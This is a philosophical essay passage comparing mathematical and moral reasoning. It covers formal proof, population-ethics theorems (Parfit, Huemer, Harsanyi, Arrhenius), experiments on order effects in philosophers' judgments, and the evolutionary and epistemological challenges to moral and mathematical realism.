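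Up to this point, the dispute was about who had understood whom. In 2026, both Mochizuki and outside mathematicians reported on attempts to formalise the argument in Lean. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) says the logic of his theory is simple, so he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without "false misinterpretations". By April his group had written only "skeletal" code for part of the first of five planned stages. At the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan, a team led by Fumiharu Kato is trying to verify the theory in a separate project called LANA.

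In an interim report published in July, the LANA team said it had no proof of one claim, that two things in the argument are compatible. Woit (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in *Various and Sundry* that this vindicates Scholze and Stix, since the gap is where they said it was. The report, as quoted by a reader in the comments, is more favourable to Mochizuki. It says that the problem Scholze and Stix described does not defeat his strategy, and that the unproved claim is "not manifestly false". Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most experts still regard the conjecture as open.

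Lean has therefore not settled the dispute. Failing to formalise an argument doesn't refute it, because someone may yet supply the missing step. But everyone can now see which particular claim needs a proof. Moral philosophers can get this far too. In the trolley cases, they can easily find the disputed premise, such as that pushing a person and diverting the trolley are morally alike, but they don't agree on what would establish it.

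### Morality as a fixed computation

Dai was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, who thinks that morality is a matter of logic. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that "right" refers to the answer to a fixed question, not to whatever the speaker wants. He compares this with a calculator. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator computes a sum, so the answer it displays can be wrong. If it instead computed "what do I display when someone presses 2 + 3?", any answer it displayed would be correct. On this view, a pill that made people want to murder would stop them from acting on the answer to the moral question, but it would not make murder right.

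In his later essay *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky describes three people who find an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks each should get a third, and Xannon wants to take everyone's ideas of fairness into account. Yudkowsky says that if nothing else is relevant, fairness simplifies to the mathematical procedure of splitting the pie into equal parts. Pigliucci quotes the example in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). Yudkowsky also argues that no change to the physical world would make it right to slaughter babies, and infers that rightness is logical and not physical.

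Even if this is correct, it does not give anyone a way to check a moral argument. Yudkowsky admits this in the comments on Dai's post. He says he has not given morality an "effective description", meaning one that people could apply without relying on their own moral sense. His moral arguments appeal to reasons for action that he hopes other people share. He claims only that these reasons have an effective description, and that any idealised version of them would too.

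Dai replies that this claim is either too weak or too strong. If it means only that an algorithm could describe a person's moral thinking, the same is true of literary criticism. If it means that our reasons for action are the unknown axioms of a consistent system, nobody is in a position to know that.

An algorithm can easily lack the properties Dai has in mind. Suppose someone accepts every moral claim she meets unless it contradicts the claims she has already accepted. She meets three claims that cannot all be true: diverting the trolley is permissible, pushing the man is wrong, and the two acts are morally alike.

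| Order in which she meets the claims | Claim she rejects | What she ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting is permissible; the acts are alike; pushing is wrong | Pushing is wrong | Both acts are permissible |
| Pushing is wrong; the acts are alike; diverting is permissible | Diverting is permissible | Both acts are wrong |
| Diverting is permissible; pushing is wrong; the acts are alike | The acts are alike | Only diverting is permissible |

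Her procedure is a fixed computation that we can study with logic, but her moral views still depend on the order in which she met the claims. Yudkowsky could reply that "right" refers to an idealised procedure without this defect. He would then have to say which idealisation he means, since there are many ways to remove the dependence on order and they support different moral views. Dai asked him for something like this, an account of how moral arguments and reasons for action combine to produce a final answer, and did not find one in his posts.

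### The Pythagorean reply

One commenter on Dai's post objected that early mathematics had the same problem. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of number and split into warring camps over whether irrational numbers exist. They may well have reached different answers depending on their state of mind or how someone framed the problem. Later mathematicians still made their concepts exact. The commenter argued that bad reasoning about fairness likewise doesn't make careful reasoning about it impossible.

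Dai answered that he had claimed only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may turn out to be impossible. He compared morality with decision theory, the study of rational choice, where we also lack a definition of what counts as correct. But he thinks it reasonable to expect the right definition in decision theory to be simple, which helps people search for it. Human values may be complex, so moral philosophers can't rely on simplicity in the same way.

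The commenter then asked for another subject that might be impossible to reason about carefully, and Dai suggested the question of which sets really exist. This concession means that he is not contrasting mathematics as a whole with ethics. Someone deciding whether to believe the Axiom of Replacement can't use a proof checker either. Dai also remarks that we reason differently when making a concept exact than we do once it is exact. On this view, mathematicians have made the concept of number exact and can spend nearly all their time reasoning with it, whereas moral philosophers are still trying to make their concepts exact.

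The history of mathematics is therefore some reason for hope, but it is only one case. Another commenter pointed out that slower progress in ethics is unsurprising, because the natural numbers are among the simplest structures people can conceive of and human preferences are among the most complex. This difference explains the slower progress but doesn't make success in ethics any more likely.

### Pigliucci's response

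The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks Dai's idea of logic is too narrow. Logic also covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where there are no mathematical proofs but logicians can still judge how good an inference is. He concludes that moral reasoning is a form of applied logic, closer to mathematics than to literary criticism.

Pigliucci is right that proof is too high a standard for most reasoning. But probabilistic reasoning has one of the properties that Dai says morality may lack. In probability theory, the probability of a hypothesis given two pieces of evidence doesn't depend on which piece someone learns first. A detective who violates this rule has made a mistake, and we can show her where. Pigliucci offers no comparable rule for moral arguments.

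Pigliucci also finds it "exceedingly weak" to argue from the fact that people question one another's moral arguments, since people deny climate change and evolution too. This reply counters the claim that disagreement shows there is no right answer. But Dai argues that we have no method for finding out who is mistaken about ethics, and we do have one for climate change.

Pigliucci objects to Yudkowsky that logic needs axioms. Yudkowsky considers a being that wants to turn everything into paperclips, and says that morality ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. Pigliucci thinks neither logic nor physics justifies that ranking. In his view, the axioms of morality come from human nature, as Aristotle thought, and so from biology. This explains why humans start from some moral premises and not others, but it would not help with the trolley cases, where people who share a human nature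 still disagree.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

A reader told Pigliucci that people's moral judgments change with things as trivial as a smell in the room. Pigliucci agreed, but said they "ought not to", and that we should not confuse the psychology of moral judgment with its philosophy. If careful training removed such effects, Dai's worry would apply only to untrained people.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave online questionnaires to several hundred people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants judged short scenarios, including versions of the trolley cases, in different orders. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge pushing and diverting alike, mostly because they judged diverting less favourably. The order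 effects were about as large for philosophers as for the other groups. Order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and framing of moral cases affected philosophers' answers. To test framing, they asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 people, and described the same outcome either as 200 people being saved or as 400 dying. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but the delay did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion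 beforehand.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found slightly more encouraging results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). They tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople.

These experiments support Dai's fourth premise only in part. They varied the order of cases, whereas his premise is about the order of arguments, and a group's answers can show an order effect even if many of its members are unaffected. A philosopher who spends years on a problem can also go back over the cases in every order, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. Still, reflective equilibrium starts from particular judgments, and in these experiments even experts' judgments shifted for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Order might also affect how plausible a mathematician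 finds an axiom, but it cannot affect whether a given proof passes Lean's checks.

### Whether moral competence can be written down

Ethics has no procedure for checking arguments, perhaps because nobody has found the right moral principles yet, or perhaps because there are none to find. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. In his view, however carefully someone writes the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong.

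McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that there can be something to get right even where rules don't settle the answer. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. He thinks he is still doing the same thing. We could explain the rule with another rule, but he could misunderstand that too. McDowell concludes that going on correctly, even in arithmetic, depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, which rules alone cannot give us. If we accept this in arithmetic, we shouldn't take the lack of a formula in ethics to show that a kind person has nothing to know.

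This is a good reply to someone who thinks all rational thought must follow explicit rules, but a weaker reply to Dai. Whatever our grasp of "add 2" depends on, practically everyone who has learned it writes 1002 after 1000, and so does a machine. People who have learned to use the word "wrong" agree much less about whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, particularism, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He holds that moral thought does not depend on moral principles at all. His main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I may have no reason to return it to you.

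If he is right, moral arguments differ from proofs in how new premises affect them. Adding axioms never makes a proof invalid, but learning about the theft can defeat the argument for giving you the book. Some of the reversals that Dai complains about may therefore be harmless, because they happen when someone points out a relevant fact and not because moral reasoning is a random walk.

Defenders of moral principles can accept Dancy's examples. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can mention the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. We might say, for example, that having borrowed a book is a reason to return it to the lender unless the lender stole it. A particularist will reply that there could always be another exception. That may be so, but an example like the stolen book doesn't show that the list of exceptions never ends.

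Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a different objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had no features in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns this. If they do share such features, a principle connects those features with rightness, even if nobody can state it. McDowell would answer that people who don't already share the relevant concerns may be unable to see the pattern in the non-moral facts.

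Brad Hooker argues in *Moral Particularism* (2000) that we would find it hard to trust people who regarded no general principle, such as one about keeping promises, as binding on them. This is a practical reason to teach and follow principles, whether or not they capture everything that matters. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have the better argument that true principles exist, but it doesn't establish how long such a principle might be, and one too long to state would not help anybody check a moral argument.

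## What proofs about ethics can and cannot settle

Some moral principles are short enough to state exactly, and philosophers and economists have proved surprising results from them. Many of these proofs are in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Their conclusions are not obvious from the definitions, so they are the kind of moral theorem that Locke promised but never produced.

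### A proof about happy and drab worlds

In 1984 Derek Parfit found an argument that, for any world full of happy people, a world full of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better if it contained enough of them. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought something must be wrong with the argument. Huemer (2008) accepts the conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* and calls it "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics discovered thus far".

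His version of the proof compares three worlds. Numbers stand for how well a person's life goes, and at 0 it makes no difference to her whether she goes on living. The populations here are smaller than Huemer's.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 101, and 10,000 more at 1 | 20,100 | About 2 |
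| Z | The same 10,100 people as in A+, all at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

The proof uses three principles:

- Benign addition: if we make everyone in a world better off and add new people with lives worth living, the result is better.
- No preference for inequality: if two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, then that one is better.
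- Transitivity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

"Better" here means better as far as welfare goes, leaving aside things like justice and knowledge. The proof takes three lines.

1. A+ is better than A, by benign addition. The original 100 people gain one unit each, and the 10,000 newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, by no preference for inequality. The people are the same, the total and the average are both higher, and everyone is equally well off.
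3. Z is better than A, by transitivity.

Line 2 needs Z to have a higher total than A+. With m newcomers, 3(100 + m) must be greater than 10,100 + m, which is true whenever m is more than 4,900. If the people in A were happier, or the lives in Z drabber, the proof would need more newcomers but would otherwise be the same.

Huemer supports benign addition by pointing out that nobody in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A. The original people are better off in A+, and the newcomers would rather live at level 1 than not exist. He supports transitivity with an argument about combinations. Suppose that, of four unrelated things, P were better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Then P and R together would be better than Q and S together, because P beats Q and R beats S. But Q and S together would also be better than P and R together, because Q beats R and S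 beats P.

### Choosing which claim to give up

Someone who still thinks Z is not better than A has to reject one of the principles. Huemer goes through theories that do this and argues that each has a worse consequence than the one it avoids.

| Theory | Principle it conflicts with | Consequence that Huemer objects to |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a world is its average welfare | Benign addition | Adding an unhappy person can be better than adding many happy ones |
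| Lives below some positive level, such as 10, make the world worse | Benign addition | Enough lives barely worth living are worse than a world full of torment |
| No quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing the best things in life | No preference for inequality | Letting a few people hear Mozart might matter more than feeding millions |
| One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone | Transitivity | It can be an improvement to create ten billion people in agony, if those already alive gain slightly |
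| "Better than" is not transitive | Transitivity | Someone who prefers what is better could pay for a series of swaps and end up where she started |

The first two are easy to check with numbers. Adding one person at −1 to world A lowers the average from 100 to 99, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to 50.5, so adding the unhappy person is better on the average view. On the second view, with the level at 10, a person at 3 counts for −7 and a person at −100 counts for −110, so a world of 1,600 people at 3 is worse than a world of 100 people at −100.

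Huemer also argues that we should distrust the feeling that A is better than Z. When we compare the worlds, we tend to imagine living in each, and we would rather live in A. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so the size of Z's population hardly affects our judgment. The first explanation is plausible. The second is weaker for the worlds above, because Z has only 10,100 people, the population of a small town, and it is still hard to believe that Z is better than A, with its 100 very happy people.

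The proof shows only that the three principles and the claim that Z is not better than A cannot all be true. Parfit and Huemer can agree about every line of it and still disagree about which of these four claims to give up. To decide, they have to weigh how plausible each claim is, as people do in reflective equilibrium. The proof affects that weighing, since someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion now knows that she must also give up at least one of the principles.

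### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that he took to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. It concerns prospects, which are gambles over possible outcomes, and it has three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
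- The moral ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

The theorem is that, if we scale people's utilities suitably, one prospect is morally better than another exactly when its total utility is higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from with an example about dividing fruit between two people. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Suppose a coin toss decides what they get. In one version, both get the fruit they want on heads and a coconut on tails. In another, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. In both versions, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob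 has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so by the third assumption the two versions are equally good.

Let V be the moral utility of an outcome, with Ann's fruit first, and let V(coconut, coconut) be 0. Then:

½ V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides gives V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry). So the value of the whole outcome is the sum of a part for what Ann gets and a part for what Bob gets. The third assumption also ensures that each part goes up and down with that person's own utility.

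Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions of this theorem "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). Critics disagree about how much it shows. Amartya Sen objects that utilities come from rankings of gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, they add up to about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the equal distribution ranks higher under the theorem. This ranking is prioritarian, meaning that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

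To get utilitarianism, we also have to assume that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. This implies that a 50% chance of doubling your well-being and a 50% chance of losing it all is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Few people would find this obvious. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by denying that well-being has a precise quantity of its own that utility could fail to match. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions to the theorem until its conclusion is a utilitarian one. These are serious replies to Sen, but each depends on a claim beyond the assumptions Harsanyi called almost trivial.

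Other critics reject the assumption that the moral ranking obeys expected utility theory. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, and it would be equally good for either to get it, the theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

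### Arrhenius's theorem

Since some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, looked for a contradiction that does not depend on rejecting it. He proved that no ranking of populations satisfies five conditions, which go roughly like this:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
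- Priority: for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of drab ones is at least as good as slightly improving one other person's life.
- Non-elitism: it is not worse to lower one person's welfare slightly if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level as her.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
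- Weak quality addition: there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of horrible lives, such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the horrible ones together with any number of drab ones.

The last stage of Arrhenius's proof compares five populations in a circle. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest levels at which life is worth living, and he chooses the group sizes so that every condition applies.

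1. Start with a population of excellent lives and some horrible ones. By priority, it is at least as good as one in which the people with horrible lives rise to level 3 and some of those with excellent lives fall to level 3.
2. By weak quality addition, with some help from priority, that population is at least as good as a huge one in which everyone is at level 3.
3. By egalitarian dominance, the huge population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is at level 1 or 2.
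4. By non-elitism, the population at levels 1 and 2 is at least as good as one with all the original excellent lives and a great many lives at level 1.
5. By weak non-sadism, that is at least as good as the starting population, because it has lives worth living in place of the horrible ones.

By transitivity, the starting population is better than itself, which is impossible.

Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, and that we seem forced to say that no moral theory can be justified. The first claim is right about anyone who holds all these beliefs. The second goes too far, because someone whose beliefs conflict can give one up. Utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare already reject weak quality addition, since they think enough drab lives can outweigh any number of horrible ones. Their view satisfies the other four conditions, so it is consistent,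 though it may be hard to believe.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels would give up transitivity instead. Arrhenius replies that if we restate the conditions as rules about what we ought to choose, without mentioning transitivity, every available action is wrong in some situations. He also shows in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* how to prove the original theorems without assuming transitivity. Another reply to the theorems is to deny that a finite number of slight steps always leads from an excellent life to a drab one. Arrhenius needs such steps because his conditions concern slight changes, while the changes in the circle are large.

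### Gewirth's argument and the proof assistant

Huemer, Harsanyi and Arrhenius all start from claims about what is better. Alan Gewirth was more ambitious, and tried to derive a moral principle from what every agent must accept simply because she acts. His Principle of Generic Consistency implies that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, he argues:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
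2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. The same is true of every other agent.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean. They needed a logic that had symbols for "ought" and "possible" and could handle the word "I". To handle "I", they used David Kaplan's idea of a sentence that is true whenever anyone says it, such as "I am here now". They defined a right so that a person has a right to something when nobody ought to interfere with that person's having it.

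The program Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two possible worlds. Isabelle then checked the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. It also confirmed that step 6 follows by logic alone from the earlier reasoning, as Gewirth had claimed, if we understand necessity in Kaplan's way.

The work also uncovered premises that Gewirth had not stated. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add these three:

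- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- Someone successfully interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs cannot come about.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (They call this "ought implies ought to can", a change to the familiar principle that ought implies can.)

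*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), on which Benzmüller also worked, describes as minor the issues that the software revealed. That may be true of the logic, but much of the argument's moral content comes from the first added premise. An egoist can agree that she needs freedom for everything she does and still deny that anyone else ought to leave her free. She would then accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5. The premise about interference is also too strong, because it implies that if a disease makes it impossible for someone to have well-being, some individual is interfering with her.

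Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory, and a proof assistant could not defend it for them. Their work does make it much clearer which parts of his argument critics should challenge. Computers have also helped identify unnecessary premises. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, recall that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta used a theorem prover on their version of Anselm's argument for the existence of God. They discovered that one of its three premises was enough to prove the conclusion, so an atheist who accepts the logic now knows that she has to deny that premise.

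### Whether mathematics is any different

Mathematicians have also had to decide which principle to give up. They dropped the idea that every property determines a set because it leads to a contradiction. That choice was easier than the one Arrhenius presents, since the contradiction follows from that single idea and ordinary logic. Arrhenius's contradiction depends on five conditions and some assumptions about how welfare works, so there are many more assumptions that could be rejected.

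Carroll suggests a more radical view, that proofs never establish anything unconditional in mathematics either. On this view, which philosophers call if-thenism, mathematical truths only connect axioms with theorems. In a written exchange with Clarke-Doane, Carroll restricts the view to unapplied mathematics. He thinks mathematical claims that help describe some part of physical reality can be translated into physical statements. If he is right, Huemer's theorem has the same status as most of set theory.

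Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, objects that the view cannot account for claims about consistency. Take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and proves nothing false about the natural numbers. Gödel's work implies that we get a consistent system whether we add to T the axiom that T is consistent or the axiom that T is inconsistent. If unapplied mathematics contains only claims about what follows from which axioms, there is no further fact about which of these two systems is right about T's consistency.

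Carroll answers that whether a theory is consistent "is not really the important" question. Clarke-Doane asks him to suppose that T is his favourite theory of physics. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, so it predicts every possible result of every experiment. If T is consistent only relative to some axioms, then experiments also confirm T only relative to some axioms, which a physicist can hardly regard as unimportant.

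Carroll also replies by imagining a machine that searches for a contradiction in some reasonable axioms. He is happy to believe that it would never find one, but he regards this as a question about physical reality, not unapplied mathematics. Clarke-Doane points out that nobody will run such a machine forever. The question is therefore about what would happen in a situation that never arises, and calling it physical does not explain what makes the answer true. If Carroll refuses to answer questions about such situations, it is unclear why he expects no real search to find a contradiction, unless it is because the axioms are consistent.

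Clarke-Doane's side of this exchange is more convincing, but his argument supports less than full mathematical realism. It gives us a reason to think there are unconditional facts about what formal systems can prove and about the arithmetic needed to describe those systems, but no reason to think there is an unconditional fact about whether ω + ω exists. Someone could therefore still be an if-thenist about most of set theory.

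One could similarly say that the only truths in population ethics are claims like "if the three principles are true, Z is better than A". But a government deciding whether to encourage larger families would want to know whether the principles are true. Facts about consistency would still limit what it could consistently believe. If Clarke-Doane is right that such facts are unconditional, then one of them is that Arrhenius's five conditions conflict, given his assumptions about welfare and transitivity. Even an error theorist can accept this and use it to show a moral realist that her principles contradict each other.

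## Explaining how moral and mathematical beliefs could be reliable

A proof can show that a set of principles is inconsistent, but not which of the principles are true. Many philosophers think science can help answer that question in mathematics. Physicists test heavily mathematical theories against observations, but nobody seems to test moral claims this way.

### Evidence from science

Harman's contrast between mathematics and ethics depends on this idea. Clarke-Doane reconstructs his argument with three premises:

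1. Our best scientific theories include mathematical claims, understood as a mathematical realist understands them.
2. If our best scientific theories include a claim, then observation gives us some justification for believing it.
3. Our best scientific theories do not include moral claims.

The first two premises make up the Quine–Putnam indispensability argument for mathematical realism. If all three are true, observation supports some mathematical claims but no moral ones.

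Hartry Field rejects the first premise. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), he tried to show that physicists could in principle state their theories without mentioning numbers. For example, "There are exactly two lions" seems to mention the number 2, but we can say instead that there is a lion, that there is another lion, and that every lion is one of those. In restating Newton's theory of gravity, Field replaced numerical coordinates with relations between points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others. He thinks we should explain a physical system's behavior using the system's own features. Nobody believes that a mathematical function causes the moon to move, so to Field it seems "rather like magic" that citing one could explain the moon's orbit. It is much less clear how to restate quantum mechanics in this way, and Clarke-Doane asks what physical things could replace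 the vectors in that theory.

The second premise also has problems. Physicists scrutinise any proposal for a new particle, but they introduce new mathematical functions without such scrutiny, even when many others would do just as well. This would be strange if they thought experiments confirm functions and particles in the same way. Elliott Sober argues that an experiment supports a theory only against its rivals. Since rival theories in physics imply the same mathematics, no experiment that decides between them can support that mathematics.

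Nicholas Sturgeon challenged the third premise by arguing that the badness of slavery helps to explain why people came to oppose it. Some of Harman's defenders reply that badness doesn't cause anything, but numbers don't either, so this reply would exclude mathematics from science too. Clarke-Doane still thinks Harman is right here, because we can usually find a non-moral explanation that is at least as good as the moral one, whereas physicists rarely have an attractive alternative to mathematics.

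Even if the argument works, it supports only the mathematics that science needs. Science can almost certainly do without the Axiom of Replacement, and it may not need uncountable sets at all. Clarke-Doane concludes that the argument is largely irrelevant to comparing the mathematics and morality we actually believe. This seems too dismissive, because a philosopher who follows Quine and believes only the mathematics that science uses would have a reason to be a realist about some mathematics, and that reason doesn't apply to ethics. In 2014 Clarke-Doane allowed that some mathematical claims may have stronger empirical support than any moral claim. In his later précis he denies that mathematical beliefs have any better claim to empirical justification than moral beliefs, which is much harder to defend.

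Paul Horwich defends a more cautious version of Harman's view. He thinks observation supports a mathematical theory when the theory is part of our best explanation of what we observe and we interpret it as about physical things. The geometry used in general relativity, for example, describes spacetime. He agrees that a theory does not gain support merely because scientists can't do without it. He adds that nobody has established any norms for justifying ethical beliefs.

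Clarke-Doane replies that Horwich needs a clear line between mathematical and physical things, and that modern physics doesn't provide one. In the Standard Model of particle physics, every point of spacetime has "internal" spaces attached to it. One of them has axes called red, green and blue, which physicists can choose differently at each point. Charged particles curve the internal spaces, and the curvature affects the particles in turn. We could call these spaces physical, but Clarke-Doane doesn't see how that would help explain why our beliefs about them are reliable.

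Horwich was talking about justification, though, and there can be evidence for a belief before anyone has explained how people came to be reliable about its subject. Clarke-Doane's reply is a problem for Horwich only if the lack of such an explanation can remove the justification.

### The challenge from Benacerraf, Field and Street

Paul Benacerraf raised this problem for mathematical realism in 1973. Realists read "2 is prime" as the claim that a certain object, the number 2, has the property of being prime. But neither the number nor its being prime can cause anything, so it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. Benacerraf thought realists must "bridge the chasm" between numbers and the people who are supposed to know about them.

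Field turned this into a clearer challenge. He grants for the sake of argument that there are numbers, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are true, and that mathematicians have good reasons for these beliefs. He then asks how the beliefs could match the facts so well. He thinks that if this seems impossible to explain even in principle, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons people had for them. He doesn't demand the explanation itself, since people could reasonably trust their eyes long before they knew how vision works.

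Undermining a belief is different from showing that it is false. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a man who tells us about a new species of bird. If we then learn that he is a pathological liar, we lose our reason to believe that the bird exists, even though we haven't learned that it doesn't.

Sharon Street raised a similar challenge for moral realism. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For instance, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than those who didn't, whether or not parents really ought to care for their children. Street says that, as far as our concepts go, the moral truth could have been anything. The realist therefore has to say that evolution pushed us towards the truth by "sheer luck". Street rejects moral realism but keeps morality. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, it isn't surprising that our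 attitudes match them.

Clarke-Doane objects that we don't respond like this in other cases. When we find out about the liar, we give up our belief in the bird rather than decide that facts about birds depend on what we think. Street can answer that we have plenty of other evidence that birds exist independently of us. Part of her dispute with moral realists is whether they have comparable evidence.

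### Clarke-Doane's search for a common principle

Many philosophers assume that Field's challenge applies to ethics much as it does to mathematics. Clarke-Doane tests this assumption by looking for a plausible principle that would explain why the challenge casts doubt on both moral and mathematical beliefs.

He begins with mathematics, where it seems impossible to explain how beliefs such as "2 is prime" could be reliable, because neither the number nor the property of being prime causes anything. This reasoning doesn't apply to "Osama bin Laden is wicked", because bin Laden was a man who affected the world.

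We could extend the problem to ethics by saying that it arises whenever we ascribe a property that causes nothing, whatever the object is. Clarke-Doane's counterexample is the property of being a restaurant. We can explain anything a restaurant does by its cooks, its customers and their money, so the property of being a restaurant adds nothing to the explanation. Yet no philosopher thinks it is impossible to explain how people can tell which places are restaurants.

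The explanation is that being a restaurant depends on things that do have effects. If the Diner weren't a restaurant, people wouldn't pay to be served food there, and George wouldn't believe it was one. Philosophers say the property supervenes on these other facts, meaning that two places can't differ in whether they are restaurants unless they differ in some other way. We might therefore limit the problem to properties that have no effects and don't supervene on anything that has effects. Clarke-Doane finds this principle plausible, but it no longer applies to ethics. Nearly everyone agrees that two acts can't differ in whether they are wrong unless they differ in some other way. It doesn't apply to mathematics either, because mathematical facts can't vary at all.

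His next candidate principle is that we can't explain our reliability about a property that causes nothing if our concepts and the causal facts don't determine which things have it. Someone who understands the word "restaurant" and knows everything that happens at the Diner can work out that it is a restaurant, but someone who understands the word "wrong" and knows every detail of the footbridge case can still wonder whether pushing the man is wrong. This principle does seem to apply to both morality and mathematics. Weyl and Nelson understood the relevant mathematical concepts but denied standard claims about numbers, and it is hard to see how concepts alone could guarantee that there are any sets. Clarke-Doane thinks this principle underlies Street's challenge.

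He rejects it because our concepts and the causal facts don't guarantee that there are any restaurants. If they did, we couldn't understand the view of some metaphysicians that there are only particles arranged in various ways, and no ordinary objects such as tables or restaurants. We can understand this view, even if we think it is absurd.

One could reply that knowing which places are restaurants, assuming there are some, is different from knowing that there are any. Clarke-Doane answers that we can turn doubts of the first kind into doubts of the second. Suppose that, by definition, all sets can be well-ordered. Then nobody can sensibly wonder whether some sets can't be. But someone can still wonder whether there are any sets, or only "set-like" things that resemble sets except that some can't be well-ordered. Clarke-Doane thinks both doubts raise the same mystery. If so, a principle that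 covers one should also cover the other, and would then imply that we can't explain our reliability about restaurants. He tentatively concludes that moral realism may face no challenge as serious as the one Field raised for mathematical realism.

This last step is the least convincing. People who agree that restaurants exist rarely disagree about which places are restaurants once they know the facts. But people who agree that some acts are wrong can know all the facts of the footbridge case and still disagree about it. A moral realist therefore has to explain how she found the right answer among many that people seriously defend, while someone who believes in restaurants mostly has to answer the view that there are none. These two doubts may not be equally hard to answer, even if we can state them in the same form.

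### Lions and the evolutionary challenge

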